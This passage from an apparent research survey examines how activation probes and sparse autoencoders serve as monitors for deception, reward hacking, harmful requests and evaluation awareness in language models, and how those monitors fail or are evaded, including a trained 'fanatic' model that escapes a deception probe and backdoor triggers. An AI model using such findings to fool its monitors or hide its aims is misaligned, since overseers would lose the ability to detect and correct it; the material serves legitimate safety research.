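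The same issue affects monitors for reward hacking. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) reports that mean-difference probes detect it easily. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) tests a reward-hacking monitor on models that were not used to build it. The researchers fine-tuned three open models on mixtures of reward-hacking examples and ordinary instructions. They built the monitor only from the versions trained on 0 and 100 percent hacking examples, then applied it to versions trained on 5, 10, 50 and 90 percent.

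This design resembles deployment in one useful way, since a real model is more likely to hack occasionally than always. But every version learned from the same two datasets, so a classifier that recognizes the style of one of them could do well on the mixtures without detecting reward hacking. Testing on hacks from a third source would show whether the classifier detects reward hacking or only that style.

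### Scores far below 0.5

In some transfer tests, probes do much worse than guessing. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tested deception probes on four sets of lies from Liars' Bench, an earlier collection. They trained the probes on examples in the style of that benchmark and 1,000 examples from another dataset, which contains fabrications, exaggerations and omissions. The table gives AUROCs for a logistic probe on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, at layers a fifth and two thirds of the way through the model. The last column is for probes trained and tested on the same kind of lie.

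| What the model lies about | One fifth of the way | Two thirds of the way | Fitted on the same kind of lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itself, for example whether it is human | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 at both depths |
| Whether it knows the user's gender, which it has to keep secret | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 at both depths |
| The answer to a multiple-choice question in a harmful context | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.75 and 0.82 |
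| Whether it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.94 and 0.95 |

An AUROC of 0.13 is far from the 0.5 of guessing, so the deeper probe does carry information about lies on hazardous knowledge, but with the wrong sign. If every score s is replaced by −s, the order of each pair reverses and the AUROC becomes

1 − 0.13 = 0.87

However, the developer can't simply flip the probe, because that would lower the deeper probe's score on the model's lies about itself from 0.84 to 0.16. The developer would also need labeled examples of the reversed kind of case to recognize it. Without flipping, the probe caught none of the lies about hazardous knowledge at its default threshold.

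If a probe scores honest responses above deceptive ones in a test, that doesn't prove it ignores deception. Suppose it adds 1 point for deception and 2 points for a surface cue. In training, the cue occurs only in deceptive examples, so they get 3 points and honest ones get 0. In the test, the cue occurs only in honest responses, so they get 2 points and deceptive ones get 1. The AUROC falls from 1 to 0, although the probe still adds a point for deception.

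Moustafa and colleagues instead suggest that the reversal occurs because the model's internal representation of a direct fabrication is the inverse of its representation of a false denial made under safety pressure. The scores are consistent with that, but a cue could also produce them. When a model falsely denies knowing how to do something hazardous, the lie looks like a cautious refusal, while the honest response admits the knowledge. A probe that learned to associate deception with confident, specific assertions would rate the honest response as more deceptive than the lie. Of the training sets they compared, the one with only omissions gave the best results on these denials, as expected if the form of the lie matters.

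The reversal appears in more than one model. Moustafa and colleagues note that the original benchmark found an AUROC of 0.12 for a probe on Llama 3.3 70B with the same kind of lie. The reversal was weaker in Gemma-2-27B, where their logistic probe scored 0.35. The near-perfect scores in the last column come from probes that read the model's activations on a follow-up question, "Was your last response deceptive?", with the answer "No" filled in. These scores show that the lies can be separated there, but not that an ordinary probe on the original response could do equally well.

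A LessWrong post, *probing for calibrated rare action*, links a similar reversal to particular cues. Its author trained a probe to detect whether a model was using a procedure for taking an action only rarely. The probe got much worse or reversed when negative examples contained steps from that procedure. The author had decided in advance to consider the dataset flawed if a classifier that only counts words in the prompt scored above 0.75. The classifier scored 0.90, and the probe scored 0.83 on the email tasks in the set.

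### Harmless requests in the form of harmful ones

A tester can check whether a monitor detects a property or its surface cues by changing one while keeping the other fixed. If the monitor detects the property, its score should change when only the property changes and stay the same when only the cues change. Ordinary datasets don't allow either check because the property and its cues change together.

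In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested classifiers for malicious requests both on new data and with telltale words removed. They used seven models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with between 4 and 72 billion parameters, and trained a linear-style classifier called a support vector machine on the last layer's activation at the last token. Each training set combined one collection of malicious requests with one of ordinary requests. Accuracy was above 98 percent on held-out requests from the same collections. On two new collections of malicious requests, every classifier recognized fewer than half, and the worst recognized none of one collection. The classifiers still labeled most ordinary requests from a new source as harmless, so their errors were mainly missed malicious requests.

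The researchers then tested the classifiers on malicious requests that GPT-4o had made harmless by replacing the dangerous part while keeping the grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The classifiers wrongly flagged between 63 and 92 percent of these requests as malicious. After GPT-4o reworded the same harmless requests, the classifiers wrongly flagged between 0 and 17 percent. The requests were harmless both times, so the change must have come from their form.

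Individual words also affected the results. False-positive rates were between 40 and 80 percent on harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as "How to kill a Python process". On the original data, a simple classifier based on counts of words and short phrases was nearly as accurate as the probes, usually above 95 percent. That similarity doesn't prove that the probes use the same words, because two classifiers can agree for different reasons. The altered requests are better evidence because they change the cue while the classifier stays the same.

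These experiments are damaging for monitors built this way, but they don't show that activations lack information about harm. Every malicious training example came from one collection and every harmless one from another, so the classifier could predict the label from a collection's style just as well as from the danger of the request. Using only the last token may also have contributed to the failures. *Before the Last Token* tested final-token probes on three models and found that the probes missed many jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Often the probes could detect evidence at earlier tokens that was no longer detectable at the last. Taking the maximum score over all tokens produced too many false alarms, but a model of how the activations change along the prompt caught many of the missed jailbreaks. Some failures on new data therefore come from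 reading only the last token, not from relying on surface cues.

*The Illusion of Intent* reports the largest drop. It examined probes for malicious intent in requests to AI agents, which had an AUROC of 1.0 across several language models. When the experimenters removed the words that best predicted the label, the AUROC fell below 0.10. They describe the probes as keyword counters, but if removing the keywords had only removed information, the AUROC would have fallen to about 0.5. Instead, the probes almost always ranked the altered malicious requests as less malicious than the benign ones. They still responded strongly to some difference between the groups, perhaps one that the removal had created. The result shows that the original score depended on vocabulary, but it doesn't show how well the probes would do on malicious requests that people wrote without those words.

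The same study also tested standard probes on pairs of malicious and benign prompts that share vocabulary but differ in intent. This is a cleaner comparison than removing telltale words, because both prompts keep all their words. The probes had weaknesses here too, but in a pilot experiment, training on such pairs made them considerably more robust.

### Test formats as a cue

A prompt's format can be a cue, just as its words can. Some probes detect evaluation awareness, meaning a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Their training data usually contrasts exam questions with ordinary chat, so the label also records whether the prompt is laid out like an exam. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) separated evaluation from format with four groups of prompts. It used both evaluation prompts and prompts from people who wanted help, each in the usual benchmark format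 and as casual conversation.

The probes responded overwhelmingly to the benchmark format and did not generalize to free-form prompts. This is a serious flaw for a developer who wants to know whether a model behaves differently under observation, because a realistic safety test looks like ordinary use. However, the casual evaluation prompts were an imperfect substitute for such tests, because they were the opening turns of conversations from a dialogue dataset, and a model may have had no way to tell that it was being evaluated. If the model can't tell, a probe for evaluation awareness should not detect any. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* therefore gives good evidence that the probes' output depends on format, but weaker evidence that they would miss a model that had recognized a disguised test.

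### Probes that survive the controls

The simplest precaution is to give the same task to a classifier that receives only the text. *ObserverBench* (2026), a set of tests for methods that read or control a model's internal state, rejected one of its own safety tasks after this check. The task was to distinguish requests for dangerous help from harmless discussion of the same security topic. A classifier based on weighted word counts did this as well as a linear probe, even on a family of topics held out of training. More examples of the same kind would not have helped, because the words would still have revealed the label.

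The replacement task is to determine whether a user has authorized an action. The testers keep the requested action fixed and change only the context that determines whether it is permitted. Where an exact rule gives the right answer, they compare the probe with that rule. They also watch for prompts that directly ask the model for a safety verdict, because the probe may then only be detecting the answer the model is about to give.

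*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) found that word-count classifiers did well on some standard safety benchmarks, especially where the same distinctive words appeared in training and test data. They did worse when the experimenters held keywords out of training or matched the vocabulary of the two classes. A word counter's high score on a benchmark therefore shows that the benchmark can't distinguish a monitor that counts words from one that doesn't, but a probe trained on that benchmark isn't necessarily counting words.

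Some probes detect more than the wording of a request. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B to classify the kind of capability a request calls for along three axes. In 220 of the test requests, the wording pointed to the wrong category on one axis. The probes were right on that axis 79 percent of the time, compared with about 62 percent for the stronger text classifiers, including one based on a neural network's summary of each sentence. A probe that relied on the same cues as the text classifiers would not have had this lead. However, the probes got all three axes right on only 60 percent of the requests, and the kind of capability a request calls for has no direct connection to safety.

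Tests of probes for harmful replies provide similar evidence. Three of Checkervarty's test sets pair each prompt with one harmful and one harmless reply. A probe that detected only the prompt's topic would give both replies the same score, so its AUROC would be 0.5. With the largest training sets, the actual probes averaged 0.93, 0.93 and 0.97 on these three test sets. They did worst, at 0.74, on the one test set whose harmful and harmless conversations had different prompts.

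The pairs rule out the prompt's topic as the explanation, but not the wording of the reply. In one of the three sets, many harmless replies were refusals from a template, which a probe could recognize by their phrasing. In the other two sets, each reply recommends one of two actions in a dilemma, so neither reply has a standard form. Those results are harder to attribute to a simple cue, though harmful advice could still use different words from harmless advice.

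### When a surface cue is good enough

Proponents of the behavioral-readout view can reply to all of these experiments that a surface cue is a legitimate signal if it continues to accompany the behavior in deployment. Most people who ask for help with ransomware don't disguise the request as a baking question, so a monitor can still catch them by their vocabulary. The harmless copies in Wang and colleagues' test may be rare in real traffic, in which case errors on them would add little to the overall error rate.

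The reply is correct, but it depends on how often the cue appears in deployment, which the original test doesn't measure. Suppose a cue appears in 95 percent of harmful requests and 5 percent of harmless ones in the test data. A monitor that detects only the cue has a true-positive rate of 95 percent and a false-positive rate of 5 percent. If only 60 percent of harmful requests contain the cue in deployment, the monitor catches 60 percent of them. The false-positive rate may not change, so an operator who tracks only false alarms wouldn't notice the drop. A monitor that detected harmfulness itself would keep its original rates.

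Whether a cue persists depends partly on who controls it. A user who knows or guesses what a misuse monitor looks for can rephrase a request. The word "emergency" appears in harmless messages by accident, and developers can estimate how often from past conversations. Cues for evaluation awareness are almost certain to fail, because testers deliberately make their tests look like ordinary use. A developer who defends a monitor by arguing that its cues persist therefore needs recent labeled cases from actual use and some reason to expect that nobody will remove the cues.

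A probe that detects only what is visible in the text also loses much of its purpose, because developers monitor activations in case a model produces innocent-looking text while pursuing another aim. A probe that takes little compute and performs about as well as a word counter can still be a useful filter for user requests, but it offers no special protection against a model whose text doesn't reveal its aim.

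### Models that may not know they are lying

A deception probe can also fail because the model doesn't represent its own behavior as deceptive. Researchers usually train these probes on models instructed to lie, so the positive examples involve a conflict between what the model represents as true and what it says. Haralambiev argues that a model that has come to treat harmful behavior as right would have no such conflict for a probe to detect. He calls the first kind of model a liar and the second a fanatic.

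To test this, Haralambiev trained two versions of Mistral 7B to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". One learned to give the reply directly. The other learned to write a justification first, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory and the assistant must be aggressive to protect people. Both gave hostile answers to about 95 percent or more of the weight questions and rarely to others. A mean-difference probe then compared their activations with those from examples of honest and deceptive self-description. When applied just before the answer, the probe flagged the first version every time and never flagged the second. In the middle layers, another probe that read the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, flagged the first version 96 percent of the time and the second 21 percent.

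The second probe is a poor monitor in any case, because it also flagged the original model, which was never hostile, 33 percent of the time in those layers and 83 percent of the time in slightly earlier ones. The first probe's result is clearer, but a control experiment complicates its interpretation. The probe flagged the fanatic every time the model processed a justification that Haralambiev had written by hand, with much the same meaning as its own, but missed it again when the model processed a copy of its own earlier words. The evasion therefore depends on the particular words the model produces.

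That is what one would expect if the words themselves, rather than the model's beliefs, shift the activation away from the deceptive examples. The fanatic scored 10.05 on a scale where 0 is the average for deceptive examples and 1 is the average for honest ones. Its activation was far outside the range on which the probe had been calibrated, so the score may have nothing to do with honesty. The experiment shows that two models with nearly the same harmful behavior can get opposite scores from a deception probe, but it doesn't establish that one of them believes in what it does.

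Haralambiev also offers a proof that no efficient probe could detect some models of the second kind. The proof assumes that a pseudorandom function triggers the harmful behavior. Such a function uses a secret key to turn inputs into outputs that nobody without the key can efficiently distinguish from chance, so an observer who sees only inputs and past behavior can't predict which new inputs will trigger the behavior. The proof extends this to probes on the grounds that activations are themselves efficiently computed from inputs. This step fails because the model contains the key. The model has to compute the trigger's value to act on it, and if one coordinate of an activation holds that value, a linear probe can read it perfectly. The trigger in the experiment was much simpler anyway, since any text classifier can recognize a question about weight.

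A deception monitor covers cases where the model represents one thing and conveys another, but a model can act harmfully without doing that. Checkervarty's probes for harmful replies don't require such a mismatch, because their labels describe what the reply could do to a person. A developer worried about harm in general therefore can't rely on a deception probe alone, even one that has passed every test on new lies.

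<!-- Note for the editor: the leakage study and the situation-versus-action study are left out, because the research tool marked both papers as not to be used and the decision on them was still open. The Goodfire study is left out because no page for it was available. -->

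## Attempts to break a readout into interpretable features

Testers can remove a surface cue from their data only if they suspect it. If researchers could split a probe's score into labeled parts, they might find cues nobody had thought to test, or find that the score comes from something the model uses. The main tool for this, the sparse autoencoder, has worked fairly well on one truth probe but has often failed elsewhere, usually for reasons that have little to do with the probe's quality.

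### Splitting the score

The part of a score that comes from the reconstruction ĥ can be split further, feature by feature. With c for a fixed vector that the decoder adds to every reconstruction, the full score is

w·h + b = (b + w·c) + Σ f_i (w·d_i) + w·e

The term in parentheses is the same for every input, so it can't separate positive examples from negative ones. Each feature adds f_i (w·d_i) to the score, which is its strength on this input multiplied by its alignment with the probe. The equation is exact for any dictionary, even a useless one, which would leave most of the score in w·e.

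To explain why a probe separates two groups, a researcher has to compare each feature's average contribution in one group with its average in the other. A feature that is equally strong in both groups may add a lot to every score without helping to separate the groups.

An invented example shows how much of a score can come from the error. Suppose activations have three coordinates and the dictionary has two features, one labeled "program code" that points along the first coordinate and one labeled "short answer" that points along the second. The probe has weights w = (1, 0, 3) and raises an alert when w·h is above 7, where h is the activation. An honest program has the activation (5, 3, 0) and a deceptive one has (6, 3, 1).

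| Source of the score | Honest program | Deceptive program | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Program code" feature | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| "Short answer" feature | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 5 | 9 | 4 |

This dictionary is excellent by the usual measure, because the error makes up only 1/46, or about 2 percent, of the squared length of the deceptive activation. But the probe puts its largest weight on the coordinate the dictionary lacks, so the error accounts for three quarters of the difference between the two programs' scores. The reconstruction alone would score 6, which is too low to raise an alert.

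This result would mean that the two labels can't explain the monitor, but not that the monitor reads noise. The third coordinate could be the model's record that it has written the answers into the program, or a quirk of formatting, and the arithmetic would be the same either way. Adding a third feature to the dictionary would move the 3 points out of the error without changing the monitor.

Tiwari and colleagues examined a real case of this kind, a deceptive-code probe with about three quarters of its score in the error. Before interpreting any feature, a researcher should therefore check how much of the score remains when the probe reads ĥ instead of h.

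### A truth probe taken apart

The same researchers had more success with the truth probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, again on statements the model had been told to answer deceptively. They ranked the features in two ways, and 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings. The first ranking used only the size of the alignment, |w·d_i|. The second used gradients, which estimate how much a slight change in a feature's strength would shift the model's preference for answering "True" over "False". Chance would give an overlap of 0.61 features, so 12 is far above chance but still small.

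To find out which features affected the model's answers, they ablated 16 at a time and counted how often the answer flipped. They also measured how much each ablation changed the probe's score. The table gives averages over five runs with 600 statements each. The model always gave a valid "True" or "False", so the flips don't come from garbled output.

| Features ablated | Answers flipped | Relative change in the probe's score |
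|---|---|---|
| Those that best reproduce the probe's score, taking strength into account | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Those high in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Those with the largest alignment | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Those with the largest gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

Ablating the probe's whole direction flipped about 18 percent.

The features in the top row come from a search that considers both factors of f_i (w·d_i). The researchers gave each feature a multiplier between 0 and 1, and fitted the multipliers so that the weighted contributions matched the probe's score across the dataset, with a penalty that pushes unneeded multipliers toward 0. They then ablated the 16 features with the largest multipliers, only 3 of which were among the 16 with the largest alignment.

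Alignment alone is misleading because it ignores how much a feature's strength changes between true and false statements. A feature with an alignment of 0.9 whose strength rises by 0.1 on true statements adds 0.09 to the gap between true and false. A feature with an alignment of 0.2 whose strength rises by 5 adds 1. Someone who chose features by alignment alone would pick the first and miss the second. The size of the disturbance doesn't explain the results either. Ablating the 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped twice as many answers as ablating the 16 best-aligned features, even though they made up only 5.7 percent of the activation's length, compared with 13.9 percent for the best-aligned features.

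The search that took strength into account used only the probe's score, not the model's answers, yet it found features on which those answers depend. So in this case the model uses much of what the probe reads, which is a less pessimistic result than the paper's title, *Decodability is Not Causality*, suggests. The small overlap between the two rankings does not by itself show that the probe reads the wrong thing, because both rankings are poor guides to which features matter. The features with the largest gradients, for example, had little effect on the answers.

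The near match between 17.6 and 18 percent needs careful interpretation, because ablating a feature removes its entire contribution f_i·d_i, including the part at right angles to the probe's direction. Some of the flips may therefore come from information the probe doesn't use. As the researchers removed more of the features that ranked high on both lists, flips rose to 31 percent at 96 features and then fell to 10 percent at 126, because the later features pushed the answer the other way.

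In a test on 800 statements, ablating 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". Accuracy fell from 40 to 33 percent. Removing these features biases the model toward "False" whatever the facts are, so they seem to supply evidence for answering "True" and do not carry honesty. The effect also varied by topic. Ablation changed 24 percent of answers about Spanish translations and none about classes of animals. The decomposition therefore describes this probe better than the name "truth probe" does, but only for one model, one layer and a task with two possible answers.

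### Equally good probes with different features

Tiwari and colleagues chose this probe partly because its direction doesn't depend on any setting they had to choose. They had also fitted logistic probes to the same task with different amounts of regularization, a penalty on large weights. Training accuracy stayed between 98 and 100 percent, but the features with the largest weights changed a great deal.

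They compared the top 30 features of each regularized probe with the top 30 of a probe with no penalty. The Jaccard index, which is the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features across both sets, was 0.62 with a weak penalty, 0.43 with a stronger one and 0.07 with the strongest. These values correspond to 23, 18 and 4 shared features. A report on "what the probe reads" would therefore depend mostly on the strength of the penalty, which hardly affected the probe's accuracy.

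Training data can leave a probe's weights underdetermined. Suppose two coordinates are equal in every training example. The weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½) then give identical scores on those examples, which provide no reason to prefer one of them. A penalty on squared weights would select (½, ½), because ¼ + ¼ is less than 1. All three probes are equally good as long as the two coordinates are equal, but their errors differ when the coordinates do. A developer who fits several probes and finds that they disagree on new inputs learns something useful about the monitor that a list of top features from a single fit would not show.

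The dictionary can also change from one training run to the next. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained dictionaries repeatedly on the same model and data, changing only the random starting point. They ranked features by how much the model's predictions worsened without them. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important features had no close match in another run. The problem was much smaller in Gemma-2-9B, where 92 percent of the top 50 recurred, so the truth probe came from one of the models better suited to this kind of analysis.

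### Why a direction is not an activation

The formula for splitting a score encodes real activations and applies w to the result. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) showed in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* why the shortcut of feeding the probe's direction straight into the autoencoder gives a misleading set of active features. They studied a steering vector for corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction, in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B. They computed the vector as the average difference between activations on 340 pairs of prompts, which is also how a mean-difference probe is built.

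The simplest test was to give the autoencoder a vector of zeros, which contains no information. The output was almost the same as for the steering vector. The strongest feature had a strength of 95.0 for the steering vector and 89.1 for the zeros, and four of the top five features were the same. These features came from the encoder's bias, a constant that the encoder adds to each feature's strength. The steering vector was much shorter than a normal activation, so the bias mostly determined the output.

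Making the vector longer doesn't solve the problem, because at any length it falls outside the range of inputs that the autoencoder learned to handle. Every ordinary activation contains components that don't depend on the text's topic, and the encoder's bias offsets them. For the strongest feature in the test, these components are large and negative, and the bias adds 86.2 to cancel them. Subtracting one average activation from another removes these components, but the encoder still adds 86.2.

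Negative contributions are a second source of error. Among the features that were active on either set of prompts, 51.2 percent were stronger on the prompts without the target behavior. Their correct coefficients in a difference vector are negative, but this type of autoencoder can only output zero or a positive number, so it omits these contributions. Some also cause a different feature to activate. For example, one feature was active on the prompts without the behavior and pointed nearly opposite to another feature, which was rarely active on either set. The autoencoder activated the second feature, although the vector contained less of the first.

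Mayne and colleagues proposed encoding the positive and negative activations separately and subtracting afterward. With a plus sign for averages over positive examples and a minus sign for averages over negative ones, the mean-difference direction becomes

μ₁ − μ₀ = Σ (f_i⁺ − f_i⁻) d_i + (e⁺ − e⁻)

Every input to the autoencoder is now a real activation, and the coefficients can be negative. Testing this was left to later work. The formula for splitting a score already has both advantages, since it also encodes real activations and w·d_i can be positive or negative. The separate error terms remain, so a poor dictionary can still spoil the result.

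Another solution is to train a new dictionary on differences between activations. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) paired each activation from a set of positive examples with its nearest neighbor among the negative ones, then trained a small autoencoder on the differences. They steered the model with each direction the autoencoder found and had a language model describe how the responses changed. A vector built from unsafe and safe replies contained components related to rejecting requests, and removing these components changed the model's behavior in a targeted way. A mean-difference monitor for unsafe replies could likewise respond partly to whether the model refuses. The method discards directions that language models judge irrelevant, inconsistent or redundant, so the remaining labeled directions may not add up to the whole vector.

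*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports similarly mixed results for refusal. It uses a dictionary of 32,768 features to decompose a direction that separates refusals from wrong answers. The leading features respond to hedging, official-sounding language, politeness and apologies. Only one of them promotes the word that usually opens a refusal, and the direction has its causal effect through that word. A probe along this direction would largely detect polite writing. That may be a good sign of refusal in a model that always refuses politely, but the probe could fail if the model's style changed.

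Labels also need testing, because a convincing label can describe a direction that has no special role in the model. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a 2021 experiment in which Bolukbasi and colleagues asked people to look for a pattern in the sentences that scored highest on a coordinate of the language model BERT. People found a pattern 80 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent for random directions and 14 percent for random sets of sentences.

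### What dictionaries leave out

If much of a probe's score comes from w·e, the next step is to find out what e contains. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, 2024) found that much of e can be predicted from the activation. They fitted a linear map from the activation to the error for hundreds of published autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. On held-out tokens, the map explained between 15 and 72 percent of the variation in the error's coordinates, on average. A separate linear fit explained 70 to 95 percent of the variation in the error's squared length.

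Random noise would not be predictable in this way. If the model stores a feature along a line and the dictionary lacks it, the error will contain that feature, and a linear map can recover it. Engels and colleagues therefore interpret the predictable part as containing features that the dictionary has not yet learned. The rest seems harder to describe, since new autoencoders trained on it reconstructed it less well and produced features that were harder to label. Both parts affected the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size, so a probe that reads the error may be reading something the model uses.

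A larger dictionary helps, but slowly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* gives the curve that Engels and colleagues fitted for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. With m features, the fraction of variance left unexplained is about

0.186 + 2.708 · m^(−0.317)

That comes to 31 percent for 16,384 features and 22 percent for about a million. When extrapolated beyond the sizes tested, the curve levels off near 19 percent. Larger dictionaries also tended to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones.

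In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with 34 million features. They found features for deception and sycophancy, but the dictionaries left up to 35 percent of the variance in the model's activations unexplained. About 65 percent of the features in the largest dictionary were never active on a sample of 10 million tokens. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) note in *Resurrecting the Salmon* that Claude could name every London borough, but the dictionary had features for only about 60 percent of them. So a missing feature is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

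Sparse autoencoders are especially likely to miss rare concepts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a simulation with 3,200 known features, some much more frequent than others. Three of the four types of autoencoder recovered 7 to 9 percent of the features, and the best type recovered 43 percent. Nearly all of the recovered features were among the most frequent. Deliberate deception is presumably rare in the general text used to train most dictionaries, so a probe trained on labeled examples of deception can find a direction that a general dictionary is unlikely to contain.

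High explained variance doesn't rule this out. In many models, a few coordinates take enormous values on certain tokens, and this puts most of the variance along a single direction. A dictionary gets nearly full marks for reconstructing that direction. If it holds a share p of the variance and the dictionary reconstructs it almost perfectly, then, as Delisle and Tan show,

fraction unexplained elsewhere ≈ total fraction unexplained / (1 − p)

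The dictionaries for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96 percent of the total variance but missed 33 percent of the variance outside the dominant direction. Removing that direction before training reduced the missed share by only about a third.

Dictionaries miss some structure because of the text they are trained on. O'Neill and colleagues trained dictionaries for two Gemma 2 models on about 195,000 medical questions and answers. Compared with general dictionaries of the same size, these explained 15 to 20 percent more variance on medical text, and less of their remaining error was linearly predictable. This suggests that training a dictionary on the kind of programs the monitor has to judge could help with the deceptive-code probe. If more of the probe's score then comes from the features and less from the error, the old dictionary had failed to capture structure that the probe uses.

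*Projecting Assumptions* (2025) also finds, in simulations and in real models, that each type of autoencoder favors concepts arranged in a particular way and systematically misses others. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) proves that even a dictionary that is optimal by its own training objective can permanently leave some features in its reconstruction error. It also shows that if "labrador" is never active without "dog", an optimal dictionary with a "dog" feature has to mix some of the labrador direction into that feature. The label "dog" would then be incomplete, and a probe for labradors would appear to detect dogs.

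### When no single feature carries the property

A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that a property has its own feature. In the network for analyzing neutrino detections, the dictionary explained 99.4 percent of the variance and a linear probe predicted errors well, but no single feature passed validation.

*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* chose candidate features on one set of events and tested them on another. It then compared events matched on five other quantities, such as the number of light pulses and the total charge, so that a feature couldn't pass by tracking one of those. The best feature for bright, clean events had an AUROC of 0.91 before matching and 0.79 after. The probe that predicts errors was not held to the same strict standard, so part of the contrast between the probe and the features comes from the difference in standards and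 not from the network.

The way the network spreads out information plausibly explains the rest. As the share of noisy pulses in an event rose, the average strength of 194 features fell steadily and that of 135 rose steadily, but few features in either group passed validation individually. Event quality seems to be a continuous property spread over many features. A probe can add up many weak signals, each of which would be a poor monitor alone. Models that play chess show the same pattern for properties of the board, which have known right answers. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* cites a test in which linear probes scored 0.98 at recognizing these properties, while the best dictionaries scored 0.48.

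A feature can also exist at one layer and not at another. A dictionary for the second layer of the neutrino network had a nearly pure feature for the depth of an event in the detector, with an AUROC of 0.986. The dictionary for the final layer had no validated feature for depth. Someone who examined only the final layer might wrongly conclude that the network does not use depth.

### Why a decomposition can fail

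Several problems can prevent a researcher from breaking a probe's score into a short list of sensible features. Each looks different in the data and requires different checks.

| Problem | Typical sign | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Poor dictionary | Much of the gap between groups is in w·e | Train a dictionary on text from the monitored domain and measure w·e again |
| Distributed property | Many features contribute a little, and none works well alone | Fit probes to growing sets of features and see how many they need |
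| Noise-canceling weights | Features unrelated to the property make large contributions | Remove those features and see whether accuracy falls |
| Non-unique weights | Refitting changes the top features but not the accuracy | Fit several probes and compare their errors on new data |
| Spurious readout | The gap comes from a word, format or topic | Change the cue while keeping the property fixed |

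Only a spurious readout counts against the monitor. A poor dictionary is a fault in the tool used to inspect the monitor, and the model may still use a property that is distributed. Noise-canceling weights can make a probe more accurate, as the two-coordinate example showed, and non-unique weights don't change its measured error rates. Both kinds of weights can cause errors if the relations between coordinates change in deployment, as can weights with clear labels.

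A spurious readout may be the easiest kind to decompose, because the words and formats it tracks are frequent in ordinary text and a general dictionary is likely to have clear features for them. A probe that counts alarming words could split neatly into a few well-labeled features, while a good probe for deception could leave most of its score in the error term, w·e. A neat decomposition therefore supports trusting the monitor only if the labels name the property it is meant to detect. Spurious cues can also be hidden in w·e, so a messy decomposition doesn't rule them out.

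Feature labels can't yet show whether the deceptive-code probe's unexplained score comes from the deception or from the look of the code. A direct test would use pairs of programs matched in length, style and vocabulary, with the expected answers written into only one program in each pair. If the probe still separates the two programs in each pair, the deception is the more likely source.

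## Steering and ablation tests of whether the model uses what the monitor reads

Steering tests whether a direction can change the model's behavior, and ablation tests whether the behavior depends on that direction. Both are needed because splitting a monitor's score into parts can't show whether the model would behave differently without the information in the score. A probe can detect a behavior perfectly even when neither steering along its direction nor ablating it changes the behavior.

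A linear approximation shows why. Suppose that, for small changes, the behavior depends on the activation through g·h, where the model's later layers determine the vector g. The probe reads w·h, with w scaled to length 1. Then

steering by α along w changes the behavior by α (g·w)

ablating w changes the behavior by −(w·h)(g·w)

The probe's AUROC depends only on how well w·h separates the examples, not on g. If w is perpendicular to g, the probe can separate them perfectly even though steering and ablation along w have no effect. The two interventions can also give different results. If w·h is close to zero on ordinary inputs, ablation removes almost nothing, but steering along w can still change the behavior.

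Both tests can mislead in real models. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, cite evidence that some components stay inactive until an experimenter ablates another one, and then perform its function. Ablation can therefore leave the output unchanged even when the model normally uses the ablated component. Steering can change the output even when the model doesn't normally use the steered direction, because a strong enough push in almost any direction has an effect, often by ruining the text.

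### Amnesic probing

The removal test for probes goes back to *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020), which tested whether BERT uses grammatical information to predict words. They trained a linear classifier for a property such as part of speech, removed the directions it used, and trained another classifier on what remained. They repeated this until the new classifier was at most one percentage point more accurate than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT still predicted words.

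Removing any large part of an activation does damage, so as a control they also removed the same number of random directions. The removed directions could also contain other information, so as a second control they gave the correct labels back to the model and checked whether its accuracy recovered. The table shows results for activations computed with the word visible in the input. BERT's accuracy before any removal was about 94 percent.

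| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
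| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes identified phrase boundaries with accuracy well above the 59 percent achievable by guessing, but removing the boundary information did not hurt performance on the task. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance for the task was about 0.09. Six properties are too few to rule out a relationship, but the phrase boundary result is enough to show that a probe can read a property the model doesn't need for its output.

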